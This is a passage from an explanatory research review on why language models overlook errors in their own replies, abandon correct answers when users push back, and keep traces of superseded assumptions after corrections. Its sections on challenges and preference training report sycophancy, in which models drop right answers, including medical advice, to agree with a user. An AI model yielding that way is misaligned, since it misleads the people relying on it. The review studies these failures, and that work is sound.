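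Tsui's conversational-role direction is the average difference between a model's activations for an error in its own reply and for the same error in a user's message, measured at the error's last token. Subtracting this direction while models processed errors in their own replies changed what they wrote. On school maths, Llama 3.1 8B's recovery rate rose from 1.9% to 25.8% at moderate strength and to 31.4% at the highest strength. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect, and adding Tsui's direction reduced recovery to about zero.

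These gains are well short of the 65.2% that Llama reached when the error really was in the user's message, so the direction captures only part of the difference. Stronger steering did not always help. On the trivial questions, Llama's recovery rose to 48.6%, then fell to 27.3% at the highest strength. Tsui tested steering on only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

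"Wait" seems to work by another mechanism. It moved the activations along the role direction by the equivalent of only 0.09 steering units in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen2.5 7B, whereas Tsui needed 3 to 5 units for substantial corrections. It may act through internal features that Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) identified in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. These features make "wait" more or less likely, and changing them can make a model start again, double-check or express uncertainty. Nobody has shown that they explain Tsui's result.

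### How one answer shifts the next

An earlier answer can also affect how a model answers a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, November 2026) measured this effect in 22 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey. The model then received a question such as "Is chess a sport?", an answer that Armstrong had inserted as the model's own, and a different question, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The study used 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups.

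The inserted answer was "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other, and nothing else differed. Armstrong defines the *coupling* as the resulting change in the log-odds of answering "Yes" to the second question:

coupling = log-odds(Yes | first answer was Yes) − log-odds(Yes | first answer was No).

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the model says "Yes" to the second question with probability 0.8 after answering "Yes" to the first, and 0.6 after answering "No", the coupling is the difference in log-odds, ln(4) − ln(1.5), or about 0.98. A positive coupling means that giving an answer to the first question makes the same answer to the second more likely.

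Changing a model's first answer shifted the probability of its second by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. In 15 of the 22, most couplings between answers were negative, meaning that a first "Yes" usually made a second "Yes" less likely. That can be sensible, since someone who considers chess a sport might be less inclined to call it a hobby. But logic does not explain why one Qwen3 model had positive couplings for 12% of pairs when prompted as a survey respondent and 81% when prompted as a helpful assistant.

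Armstrong subtracted the activations after "No" from those after "Yes" and averaged the result over many questions to get one shared direction for each model. Removing that direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect in every model. Removing a random direction left at least 75% in the 19 chat models for which Armstrong reports this comparison.

As a side effect, the removal multiplied Gemma 2 27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 15.4 and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 23 points. Most of the damage came from altering the first token of the text, which many models use as a kind of anchor for their internal calculations. When Armstrong left that token alone, perplexity rose by only 10% in Gemma and by at most 1.3% in the other 18 chat models.

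Even then, on questions asked with no earlier answer present, two small Qwen3 models gave the same answer as before the removal only 60% and 66% of the time. In those models, the direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no, and removing it changes far more than the influence of the earlier answer.

Armstrong's direction separates a "Yes" from a "No" when both are in the model's own turn, whereas Tsui's separates the model's turn from the user's when the words are identical, so we can't assume they are the same internal switch for commitment. Armstrong's experiment also never has the user give the first answer, so it can't show that the model's authorship matters. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so someone could compare the two directions in the same model. Until someone does, there is no reason to expect that removing Armstrong's direction would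 help a model notice an error.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a general theory. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If the matrix *J*ₜ describes how step *t* transforms a small disturbance, then the effect of *T* steps is

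*F* = *J*_T … *J*₂*J*₁.

The theory depends on the spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. In the simplest case, *F* multiplies the disturbance by ρ. After five applications, the disturbance is almost four times as large if ρ = 1.31, and about a third of its original size if ρ = 0.81.

Petrova and Vejsiu assume that no step can enlarge a disturbance without limit, that each step adds a smooth change to the previous state, and that *F* has a single largest eigenvalue. From this they conclude that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They predict that ordinary fine-tuning leaves ρ above 1, that reinforcement learning brings it below 1, and that the same rule holds for models that generate images piece by piece. A word such as "Wait" should work when its relative effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds

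κ* = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The theory has serious problems. In this theory, a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold κ* is then zero or negative, so any word with any effect would pass. To match Tsui's result for "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu use ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026, well below their estimate of 0.243 for the word. But at ρ = 0.95, their theory predicts no blind spot. In their proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold, then state the opposite.

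A more basic objection is that the theory treats an error in the user's message as fixed text but an error in the model's reply as a disturbance that spreads through the internal state. In Tsui's test, the experimenter inserted both errors as fixed text, so this distinction cannot explain the gap between them. An error that fades is also not the same as one the model corrects, because a wrong sum can stop affecting the internal state while the wrong total remains in the reply.

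Petrova and Vejsiu report that experiments on four models agree closely with the theory, but their figures are inconsistent. They give an average blind spot of 64.5% before any remedy, which is Tsui's average for 14 different models. Their own measurements for the four models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. The idea that errors persist because they grow inside the model may still be worth testing, but this paper provides no good evidence for it.

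### Reasoning models and real conversations

Models that reason before answering do much better on Tsui's test. Their blind spots are mostly small, and some are negative, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B still had a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine such models, and the models usually recovered. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step in logic problems improved recovery by less than one percentage point, presumably because the models were already checking their reasoning.

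All the models had solved these problems before, which makes recovery easier. Von Recum and colleagues also found that earlier disruptions did more damage, and they cite other researchers who found that reasoning models struggle when the misleading part comes at the start.

All of this happens inside a single chain of thought, before the user sees anything. The problem is different when an error reaches the reply and the model rereads it in the transcript on the next turn, perhaps without the reasoning that produced it. Armstrong's experiment is closer to this situation because it has two turns, but it turned off reasoning in the models that had it and allowed only one-word answers. Tsui could test the role direction only in small models without a reasoning stage. We can't tell from these results how often a large reasoning model overlooks its own mistakes in natural conversation, or whether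 any of the directions would still matter there.

The mistakes also differ in kind. A model can spot the error in "1 + 1 = 3" by rereading it. When the assistant tells the man with chest pain that he has reflux, the error is that it never mentions the heart, so a model that checks its own reply for false statements may find none. To study this, researchers would have to let large reasoning models reach their own diagnoses over several turns, then present the same diagnosis as the model's own or as another doctor's. They would need to include enough correct diagnoses to count how often the models switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

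## Giving up correct answers when challenged

The models in Tsui's tests overlooked errors in their own replies when nobody objected. When a user does object, models in many experiments drop their answer, even if it was right. In some other experiments, models keep their first answer, which leaves a user who has spotted a mistake with little way to get it corrected.

### Four kinds of challenge

Suppose the assistant has seen the raised troponin and told the man with chest pain to go to an emergency department. He could object in four ways:

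| Challenge | What he might write | How far it should move the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bare doubt | "Are you sure?" | Very little, though it is a reason to check |
| Assertion | "It's reflux." | Only as far as his opinion is a guide to the diagnosis |
| Argument | "It's reflux, because it started after dinner." | As far as the reasons are sound and the assistant had not already counted them |
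| New evidence | "The lab rang. That blood sample was somebody else's." | A long way |

In real life, a user's doubt carries some information even when the user gives no reason for it, because people question wrong answers more often than right ones. If a user would question 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an assistant's confidence should fall from 80% to about 57% after "Are you sure?". The assistant should check its work and, if it finds nothing wrong, keep its answer. In most experiments, a script questions the answer whether it is right or wrong, so the doubt carries no information.

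### Bare doubt

The effect of questioning an answer without giving a reason seems to depend on how much the model can write before it answers again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions, took an immediate answer, and replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens before its final answer, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which was not significant. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

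Lee suggests that an empty challenge can act as useful feedback when a model has room to reason. But the models gave their first answers without reasoning, and Lee did not test letting them reason at length with no challenge, so the improvement may come from the reasoning alone.

Other studies of small models found that pushback did mostly harm. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two challenged models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that empty challenges made models give up correct answers without leading them to fix wrong ones.

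### A stated answer

Users often name the answer they prefer, and this can move a model much further. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option on a question the model could answer correctly. When the sentence came before the question, the chat-trained models adopted the wrong option 12–52% of the time. When it came as a reply to the model's correct answer, they adopted it 61–100% of the time. Having already answered did not make these models harder to move. (The same words also express disagreement when they follow an answer, which may be why they had more effect.)

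A model that resists one kind of challenge may give way to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short accounts of everyday conduct that each model had judged "wrong" or "acceptable". They replayed every conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its judgment rose by 38 points, but a mild objection that named no answer raised it by only 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of challenge were almost unrelated.

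Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a changed answer was an improvement. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without checking, which is also premature closure, but it involves settling on the user's answer instead of the model's own. When the user stated an opposing answer and Haiku showed no working, it switched 98% of the time, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

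### When the user may be right

A model should change its answer more often when the user challenging it is right than when the user is wrong. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) measured both cases in *Geometric Parrots*, using questions about computer-generated images, such as stacks of blocks that may tip over. The program that drew each image also calculated the correct answers.

Ten commercial models first answered the questions. The researchers then replayed each answer and added a challenge. Some challenges stated another answer ("Actually the answer is X"), some added a reason, and some expressed doubt without naming an answer. The stated answer was false if the model had been right and true if it had been wrong. In a control condition, the user only asked for a final answer. The table shows six of the models, with the published rates combining all three kinds of challenge:

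| Model | Right answers abandoned | Increase over control | Wrong answers corrected | Increase over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.3% | 6.2 points | 37.5% | 15.4 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 13.1% | 10.8 points | 31.3% | 28.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 36.2 points | 52.2% | 35.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.0% | 37.9 points | 61.4% | 58.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.3% | 66.4 points | 59.9% | 53.3 points |
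| Inkling | 72.8% | 72.8 points | 61.8% | 58.2 points |

Relative to the control, Gemini gave up the fewest right answers but also gained the least from correction. Grok gave up nearly as few and gained almost twice as much. Jawaid and colleagues conclude that holding on to right answers and accepting correction are separate abilities.

This comparison depends on the control, however, in which the user merely asked for a final answer. Gemini corrected about 22% of its wrong answers in the control, while Grok corrected about 3%. Counting all corrections, Gemini fixed more of its mistakes than Grok (37.5% against 31.3%). Gemini's small increase over the control shows that the user's challenge added little to what a second look achieved, not that Gemini was the least willing to change a wrong answer.

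Sonnet 5 and Inkling gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This may be partly because the questions a model gets wrong are harder, so it is less able to recognise the right answer when a user supplies it. All ten models accepted correction least often on the last question about each image, which asked what would follow if something in the scene changed.

An overall flip rate would hide these differences. Suppose three invented models each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and then face a challenge on every one:

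| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Overall flip rate | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 60 | 17 of 40 | 20% | 74 |
| B | 15 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 20% | 50 |
| C | 3 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 8% | 62 |

A and B have the same flip rate, but the challenges raised A's score by 14 points and lowered B's by 10. A researcher who preferred a low flip rate would choose C, which keeps its correct answers as often as A does but corrects far fewer mistakes.

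Newer models did well when they had a complete solution to check. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presents a correct solution to an engineering problem but insists that it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 92.5% of the time. Even Sonnet 5, which gave up most of its correct answers about images, confirmed 80%. Because the solutions were the student's, these figures do not measure how well the models defend their own answers.

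### A written argument

A user may also give reasons for a challenge. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep a right answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They instructed a model to defend a wrong option in one, three, five or ten sentences, without hedging. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again.

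They presented each argument in two ways. In one version, the prompt did not name an author. In the other, a note told the model that it had produced the reasoning itself in an earlier session. The table shows how often each model gave up its right answer:

| Model | No author named | Attributed to the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
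| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The note raised flip rates by an average of 7.1 points. Wang and Koch found that models favour a planted answer when a prompt presents it as their own, and here the same kind of label made models more likely to abandon the answer they had just given. The note was also misleading, because the model had written the argument only after the researchers ordered it to defend that option.

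Longer arguments made little difference on average. Models gave up 48.4% of their answers after one sentence and 50.2% after ten, although the two smaller Qwen models changed their answers about 10 percentage points more often with the longest arguments. Every argument began with a statement that the wrong option was correct, so the shortest ones were close to plain assertions. *Not One Belief* also found that, for short factual answers, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the stated answer.

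The subject mattered more, with flip rates averaging 21% in elementary mathematics, where a model can check a claim by calculating, and 81% in questions about moral disputes. Even a model that knew better could give up its answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write 41% of the wrong arguments, the highest rate of the seven models, yet it changed its answer after almost all the arguments it read.

Nikeghbal and colleagues wanted to separate the content of an argument from the social pressure of a user who disagrees. They removed phrases such as "I think you're wrong", but their prompt still asked what the correct answer was "then", given the new reasoning. This may have suggested that the answer should change. They also did not ask the models again without an argument, so some of the changed answers may not have been caused by the argument.

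The researchers turned off the models' separate reasoning stage, and models that reason at length might do better. Every argument was for a wrong option, so the study could not measure whether models change their answers when they should, and a model that ignored everything the user wrote would have scored perfectly.

### New evidence

A model that ignored everything said after its first answer would be dangerous if a patient reported that the laboratory had mixed up his blood sample. Models can use new facts well, as GPT-5-mini did when Fang and colleagues revealed medical cases to it piece by piece.

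Efforts to make models firmer can also make them less able to revise an answer when they should. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares how models respond to unsupported pressure and to feedback that contains real evidence. Methods that made models yield less to unsupported pressure often also made them revise less when the evidence justified it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when several other models state an answer. It argues that new wording can make a model accept fewer wrong answers only by making it reject more right ones, or the reverse, whereas new information can reduce both errors.

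Lee saw the same trade-off in Qwen3-4B. Changing the model's activations cut harmful flips from 6.1% to zero in a test with no room to reason, but also cut correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change.

### Does preference training encourage giving way?

After fine-tuning a base model (one trained only to predict text) on example replies, developers often add preference training. People or other models compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model to produce the preferred kind. If the man with chest pain preferred "You're right, it may be reflux" to a second warning, his ratings would reward the model for agreeing with him.

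Some evidence supports this explanation. Yao and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who traced sycophancy partly to human judgments that favour agreement, and a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, which found that models' tendency to give way grew mainly during preference training. Yao and colleagues also tested 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave up more correct answers than its base model did, even among answers held with equal certainty.

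But the change had already appeared after fine-tuning on example replies. In Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, the fine-tuned version gave up correct answers most often, and preference training then reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at each stage of training. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce the problem, and is not its only source.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 versions of models from 30 training histories. In most of these histories, models began giving way before fine-tuning or preference training. For example, when developers added instruction-style texts to the later pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion went from raising the rate of flipped answers by 24 percentage points to raising it by 59. Training after the base stage typically raised or lowered this effect by about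 11 points.

These results conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, who found that base models rarely gave way. One difference is that Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers the models had given, while Huang and Cai planted a verdict whether or not the model agreed with it. A base model may readily drop a verdict it would never have chosen, which could explain the conflict, but neither study tested this.

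Post-training had a clearer effect on which answers a model gives up when challenged. In one of Huang and Cai's examples, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model started from the same base model, but on this example an opposing opinion raised the flip rate from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

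### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran and colleagues found models sticking to answers they could see, whereas the models in *Who Flips?* often gave up answers that were just as visible. Part of the explanation is that two models can feel the same influence and behave differently. Yao and colleagues measure a model's lead, meaning how strongly it prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests:

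lead = ln P(own answer) − ln P(suggested answer).

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces the model's lead for its own answer. The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the suggested one 0.05, a lead of about 2.9 (the natural log of 0.90/0.05). Another gives them 0.60 and 0.30, a lead of about 0.7. A push of 2 changes the second model's answer but not the first's. Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of two to twenty, so a chat model can look stubborn in one test even if it gives the user's opinion no less weight than the base model does.

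Experiments directly support the idea that seeing its own answer makes a model stick to it when nobody objects. Huang and Zhang also found this in recent commercial models. They planted answers that a model gave only occasionally, so that a fresh attempt would usually produce the other answer. When the models could see the planted answer, they switched about half as often as fresh attempts would imply, and adding reasons for the answer reduced switching further. When the models were shown a confident opposing opinion, however, the reasons reduced switching by only about 3 percentage points on average. A model can therefore keep its answer until somebody objects and then drop it. Kumaran and colleagues saw both tendencies at once in Gemma, which gave contrary advice about twice its proper weight even when it could see its own answer.

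**Source.** The note in *Who Flips?* shows that who makes the challenge also matters. Agreement among several sources can matter even more. When Jawaid and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna three invented replies that all gave the same wrong answer, the share of right answers it abandoned was 61 percentage points higher than in the control. Real replies from other models, which did not always agree, raised that share by only 15 points. But none of these experiments attributed the same objection to both a user and an adviser while also varying whether the first answer was shown. The idea that models defer more to users than to the adviser in Kumaran's experiment is therefore a conjecture.

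**Initial confidence.** Several experiments show that models give up their answers more often when they are unsure. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral question 21 times to measure how consistent its answers were. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on the questions where the model's answers varied most than on those where they all agreed. But models also gave up correct answers they were confident in. When Lee's challenge expressed only doubt, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. When the user named a wrong alternative, the OLMo 2 chat models gave up even the answers they were most confident in every time.

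*Who Flips?* found that when models read one another's arguments, the model being challenged explained about 77% of the variation in flip rates, compared with 12% for the model that wrote the argument. But the same model can hold firm on one task and give way on another. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, Claude Opus 5 did not give way to opposing opinions or mild disputes, even where its own answers varied, yet it gave up 38% of its right answers about images. The two experiments differed in their tasks, their prompts and the amount of reasoning they allowed, and nobody has established which of these caused the different results.

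## Corrections that are accepted but not carried through

A model that changes its answer after a correction may still keep part of the old answer. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes this is a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a software rollout failed. The assistant accepts this and adds root causes and remedies, but the memo still sounds like a board paper. It presents the failure mildly, as a learning moment, and is vague about the operational details that engineers need.

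The leftover executive tone is residue, which Lin and colleagues call "old-hypothesis contamination". It differs from forgetting, where the correction has dropped out of the model's input or lies so far back that the model doesn't use it. Here the correction is short, explicit and recent, and the model has acted on part of it. The user's message all but rules out a board meeting, so a model that took the whole message into account would have no reason to keep the executive tone. Repeating a correction may fix forgetting, but removing residue requires finding everything in the draft that depended on the old reading.

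### Clarifying early or late

Lin and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested two Google models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 290 generated writing, planning and coding tasks, plus 50 that they wrote by hand. Each task contained an ambiguity that the user settled either early or late, and a third version gave the full request. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the final answers:

| Version of the task | Pro's success rate | Flash's success rate |
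|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification early | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Clarification late | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Clarifying late rather than early lowered success by 7.2 points for Pro and 9.7 for Flash. Pro met the user's explicit constraints about 74% of the time in both cases, and Flash met them only slightly less often when the clarification came late. The models therefore seem to have used the stated requirements but still produced worse answers overall.

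This comparison is weak evidence of residue because it measures success. Residue itself did not rise consistently with later clarification in both models. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out recency bias (extra weight on whatever came last), but a simple recency bias should have made a late clarification more effective.

The judge is another weakness. Pro scored Flash higher than itself, so there is no obvious favouritism, but a judge may fail to detect the same traces it leaves in its own writing. Both models also come from one family, and much newer ones are now available.

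### Why programs keep more of the old assumption

Residue was about twice as high in coding as in writing. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, which compared how often the models acknowledged a correction with how often they acted on it:

| Task | Success, late clarification | Average residue score | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
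| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

An early assumption can spread through a program because its parts have to fit together. Suppose an assistant writes a function that looks up a customer's order and assumes each customer has only one. The function returns a single order, the invoice code reads the price from it, and the tests check for one result. If the user then says customers can have several orders and the assistant only changes the function to return a list, the invoice code and tests will still be written for one order. In a memo, by contrast, the assistant can often correct one sentence without changing the next.

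Residue may still explain only a minority of the coding failures. Three-quarters of the programs failed, and the average residue score was 0.256. The paper does not give the score's range, but if the judge used whole numbers, at most about a quarter of the programs contained any residue. The judge may have missed some cases, though, since Lin and colleagues consider residue in a program's structure especially hard to measure.

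Running the programs avoids that problem. *SpecPath* (2026) gave 14 configurations of coding agents the same requirements, either directly or through a series of revisions that ended with those requirements. Average accuracy hardly changed, but of 100 sets of runs that succeeded with the direct version, 35 failed with at least one equivalent series of revisions. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because agents can write a different program each time and each set had more than one opportunity to fail.

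### Newer models and real conversations

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks in maths, programming, database queries and commands to other software. In one problem, a user who is buying four bags proposes buying two instead, then either confirms or rejects the change. The correct total is $150 if the user confirms and $300 otherwise.

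Compared with conversations in which no change was proposed, average accuracy was 5.6 points lower after an accepted change and 8.1 points lower after a rejected one. Much of this loss came from the extra conversation, since two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The replaced requirement appeared in 31% of the new errors after an accepted change, and the proposal that the user had raised and then turned down appeared in 60% of those after a rejection.

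The size of the effect varies among recent models. On the four kinds of task combined, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61% with no proposal and 62% after an accepted change. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63% with no proposal, 60% after an accepted change and 54% after a rejected one.

Accepted changes also lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points when the original task, the proposal and the decision all came in a single message. The model had not yet replied, so an earlier answer could not have caused the drop. Some of the lingering effect must therefore come from the user's own superseded words, which stay in the transcript even if all the model's replies are deleted.

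*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a real conversation. A user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE. The model switched methods but kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. In 150 real conversations, another model flagged material wrongly carried over from earlier replies in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's answers. The most common error was following an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction.

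When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flagged cases they retested disappeared. The replacement left no old material to carry over, which makes this result less striking. They did not report regenerating those answers with the original replies in place, so some cases might have disappeared without the replacement.

### Summaries, rollback and two-phase answering

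Lin and colleagues tried several ways of managing the conversation:

| What the model worked from | Success | Average residue score |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| A summary of the conversation | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| The full conversation, with step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| A written record of the current task | 44.6% | 0.295 |

The paper gives no sample sizes for these conditions, only a total of 6,960 trials across the pilot and main experiments. Summaries improved success but increased residue. In a separate check, 62.5% of the summaries presented an open question as settled, which may explain the increase in residue. For example, a summary might record "memo for the board" when the user had only written "review". Step-by-step reasoning had little effect on success or residue.

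Asking the models to keep several interpretations open worked worst, with an average residue score of 1.029. Going from one interpretation to five raised Pro's success rate from 4.7% to 19.1% but lowered Flash's from 22.6% to 5.0%. Listing possibilities seems to help little unless something removes the ones the user has ruled out.

Explicit rollback is meant to do that by prompting the model, after the clarification, to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the corrected requirement. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the residue score fell from 0.100 to zero. However, the supplementary experiments had only 200 trials in total. The success rates are consistent with 40 trials per condition, which would mean 7 successes against 11, a difference that chance could easily produce.

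A two-phase policy settles the ambiguity before writing anything, and then writes from the clarified request:

| Policy | Committed to a wrong interpretation | Average residue score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0.0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Again the paper gives no sample size for each policy, but the figures in the first two rows are consistent only with 10 or 11 trials each. The zeros for wrong commitment are unsurprising, because a model that asks a question instead of answering has not yet committed to anything. The difference between asking first and the two-phase policy is more informative. It suggests that a model can ask the right question and still build on its first guess, though ten or so trials are too few to establish this. The tasks were ambiguous by design, so the experiment could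 not measure how often the policy would annoy users with needless questions.

Two-phase answering only helps with facts that the user can supply at the start. An assistant could have asked the man with chest pain about his sweating before recommending an antacid, but he could not have told it his troponin result because he had not yet had the test. When the result arrived, the assistant would have needed to rebuild its advice.

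Training may also help, but it can make the problem worse. *StateWise* (2026) reports that training a Llama model to follow constraints made it more likely to return to constraints that the user had withdrawn. Chen and colleagues instead trained models to answer a full conversation as they would a single clean statement of the final task. This raised the average accuracy of four models by 10.8 points, though one of them, Qwen3-8B, became worse at maths after rejected proposals.

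### Starting a new conversation

Starting a new conversation with only the corrected facts removes both the old answer and the user's outdated statements. In the experiment with accepted and rejected changes, Chen and colleagues also gave models the revised task in one message. Average accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 49.9% when the change came up during a conversation.

A user probably couldn't recover all of that gap, because the researchers wrote the clean version from the original task, whereas a user or a model would have to reconstruct it. Seven of the eight models, strong and weak alike, scored between 36% and 43% on database queries even in conversations with no proposed change. Something in those conversations, such as vague wording, may have limited all seven, and a rewrite could have the same problem.

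Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the restart. Their system measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. When the average uncertainty rises sharply from one turn to the next, the model rewrites everything the user has said as a single prompt and answers it in a new conversation. The researchers used the split instructions of Laban and colleagues, whose own repairs had recovered only part of the loss. GPT-4.1 scored as follows:

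| Task | Everything at once | Split across turns | Split, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 88.7 | 72.6 | 81.7 |
| Database queries | 86.5 | 46.0 | 96.0 |
| Commands to other software | 98.5 | 62.9 | 84.7 |
| Table captions | 54.4 | 28.6 | 31.0 |
| School maths | 89.7 | 70.7 | 91.7 |

The gains are large, but Khalid and colleagues took the no-restart scores from the earlier study and used smaller samples for their scores with restarts. These tasks also only add facts and never change earlier ones, so the results don't show how well a rewrite handles a correction.

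The rewrite can lose details. Llama 3.1 8B struggled to rewrite prompts that contained whole tables, and its caption scores fell slightly. Premature closure could also persist after the restart if the model that settled on reflux writes the new prompt and leaves out the sweating as irrelevant. The user is therefore better placed than the model to check the facts before starting again.

The timing of restarts also matters. In a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting when uncertainty rose worked better than restarting at random or every five turns, although on database queries this method restarted more than twice as often as the fixed schedule. Rising uncertainty is an unreliable sign of premature closure, because a model that has settled on a wrong answer may be quite sure of it.

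### Removing or editing the old answer

A less drastic remedy keeps the user's messages and removes only the model's replies. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify wrong final answers from conversations where the user gave information gradually or corrected it. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of these errors to the model's earlier replies. The researchers chose tasks that the models could usually solve in one message, so the share may be lower on other tasks.

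Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, compared several versions of this remedy on 3,218 questions about videos. The user revealed clues one at a time, and the video frames stayed in the conversation throughout. The table shows accuracy for four of the six models:

| Model | Replies kept | Replies deleted | Each reply replaced with "Noted." | Replies kept, full question repeated at the end |
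|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 53.8% | 55.1% | 50.4% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4% | 52.5% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 25.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8% | 27.1% | 7.9% | 26.9% |

Deleting the earlier replies helped all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points, but replacing them with "Noted." badly hurt Kimi, perhaps because it imitated the pattern. The test setup favoured deletion, since the earlier replies were mostly guesses and the model could still see the video.

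The model's earlier replies are more often worth keeping in ordinary conversations. When Huang and colleagues removed them from real chats, quality fell modestly, and it fell a lot when they also removed the user's earlier messages. In one chat, the user asked for references and then wrote that the second one didn't work, which makes no sense without the model's reply. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Lin's summaries, however, increased residue, possibly because they also compressed the user's words.

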